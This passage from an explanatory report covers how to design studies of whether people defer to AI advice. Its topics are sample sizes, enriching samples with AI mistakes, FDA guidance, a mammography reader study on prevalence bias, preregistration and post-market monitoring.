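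Giving each person more items reduces the number of people needed, but only up to a point. If each person rates 50 mistakes, the arm needs 27 people, and it needs at least 385 × 0.05, or about 20, however many items they rate. Rotating people between arms lowers this minimum, because each person's general skill then affects all the arms equally. Differences in how strongly the AI sways each person still matter, so a study with three readers provides little evidence about readers in general.

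Researchers planning a study often have to guess the correlation. Every study in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of AI for finding lung nodules on CT scans, used the same readers and cases with and without AI, but none reported the correlations needed to analyse such data properly. According to the paper, its own confidence intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

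Different people's ratings of the same item are also alike. If 39 people rate the same ten mistakes, the study reaches 385 ratings, but its result may not hold for other mistakes.

### Adding more of the AI's mistakes

When an AI errs on 2% of items, each person would have to rate about 500 items to see ten mistakes. Researchers can reduce this number by *enriching* the sample, which means including more AI mistakes than would occur naturally. They run the AI on a large pool of items with known answers, then select a larger share of its mistakes than of its successes. If a fifth of the selected items are mistakes, the study needs only the numbers in the table's first row. Enriching requires researchers to establish more correct answers, though, because finding 30 mistakes at a 2% error rate takes a pool of about 1,500 items.

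Enrichment of this kind conflicts with the FDA's advice. The agency accepts studies with extra cancers or extra cases that are difficult for clinicians, but recommends against choosing cases by how the software performed on them. This advice suits studies that estimate the software's average benefit, since a sample full of its failures would make it look worse than it is. Researchers who study independence, however, want to know how people respond to those failures. They can satisfy both aims by measuring overall accuracy on a representative sample and using the enriched sample only for acceptance rates, or by weighting the enriched sample's results to match the real error rate.

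Without this weighting, an enriched study can report complementarity that would disappear in ordinary use, as can an experiment with an adviser who is wrong half the time. Assisted raters beat the deference baseline when the AI's mistakes they correct outnumber the right answers they throw out. With e as the share of items the AI gets wrong, and r and w as the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept, this means

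e(1 − w) > (1 − e)(1 − r).

For the discriminating rater in the worked example, the condition holds only if the AI errs on more than one item in seven.

Weighting also assumes that people respond to the AI in the same way whatever the mix of items, but evidence from radiology suggests they don't. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used 758 mammograms from a Swedish screening programme, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists read them in pairs, first without AI and at least six weeks later with it, and settled flagged cases by discussion. The researchers compared the results with the original screening decisions for the same women. Sensitivity is again the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of healthy women not recalled for further tests.

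| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity | Healthy women recalled per 1,000 screened, if 10 have cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 16 |
| Study, without AI | 81% | 67% | 324 |
| Study, with AI | 75% | 86% | 138 |

The last column follows from the specificity. Radiologists who read ordinary screening images as they did without AI in the study would recall about a third of healthy women.

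Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually realised that many of the women had cancer and became readier to recall them. The AI score came with a threshold that an earlier study had set to match ordinary screening, and seeing the AI's output moved the radiologists back toward ordinary standards. With AI, the radiologists found 16 cancers that they had missed without it, but missed 39 that they had found without it.

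In this study, most of the 19-point improvement in radiologists' specificity with AI may correct a problem that the study created, because the original radiologists already had a specificity of 98% without AI.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Different radiologists made the original decisions, and they could see the women's biopsy history and reported symptoms. The unaided session always came first, so some of the apparent effect of the AI may come from the order. The study also varied the share of cancers rather than the share of AI mistakes, and the two could affect people differently.

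Researchers disagree about whether to tell readers that a sample is enriched. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* describes a study in which half of the cases were malignant and the researchers told the readers this to avoid distorting their standards. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* lists, among the uncontroversial features of a good study, that readers do not know the share of abnormal cases. Telling readers gives everyone the same expectation, but they can still adapt their standards to it, while keeping them unaware works only until they notice how many cases are abnormal.

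When a study enriches its sample, differences between arms should be more reliable than absolute rates. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* argues that enrichment may have made its readers more vigilant and better at correcting errors, so its correction rates do not apply to ordinary screening, but that the differences between arms are valid because the researchers enriched every arm equally and randomised conditions within each reader. The size of these differences can still depend on the mix of cases, since an AI has more to correct when readers have shifted their standards. Researchers can measure the effect of the mix by randomly assigning some raters to a sample with 5% AI mistakes and others to one with 20% or 40%, then comparing how often each group accepts a wrong answer.

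### Fixing the plan and repeating the study

The study produces many numbers, and researchers who choose among them afterwards could find support for almost any conclusion. *Preregistration* means publishing a dated plan before collecting data. The plan should name one main outcome, such as raters' accuracy on the AI's mistakes with and without its output. It should also set the margin for calling a result echo, the rules for excluding raters, the correct answers and the list of planted errors. If an expert checks every planted error beforehand, researchers won't have to discard some afterwards, as Dong and colleagues did.

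The FDA's recommendations include many of the same items, such as the hypotheses, the criteria for success and the reasons for the number of readers and cases. Makers can ask the agency to review their plans before the study starts. Public registration would also let outsiders compare the plan with the published results.

A result applies to particular raters using a particular version of an AI, and both change. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, fact-checking evidence helped raters in the first wave but not significantly in the third. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that device makers can agree on a *predetermined change control plan* with the FDA, which lets them make certain planned changes after approval without a new submission. A hospital may therefore be using a different version from the one in the reader study.

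Repeating a study with the same items makes the results easier to compare, but raters may remember the answers and developers may have tuned the AI to those items. The FDA encourages makers to test retrained software on new cases, but if only the display has changed, new raters who don't know the earlier results may be enough. When makers reuse cases, the agency recommends drawing them at random from a growing collection, limiting how often each appears, and reporting results separately for old and new cases.

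Regulators may come to rely more on checks after a product goes on sale. FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* invites comments until 19 October 2026 on how to monitor such devices. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that the agency is considering periodically repeating benchmark tests and having clinicians review samples. Benchmarks measure the AI alone, and clinicians who can see the AI's answers while reviewing a sample may echo them.

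Organisations can maintain an unassisted comparison group by withholding the AI's output on a random share of ordinary cases, where doing so is safe. A team that handles 1,000 cases a day and withholds the output on 5% of them would collect 50 unassisted verdicts a day. If the AI errs on 5% of cases, the team would need about five months to collect 385 unassisted verdicts on cases the AI got wrong, or longer if it allows for the same staff rating many cases.
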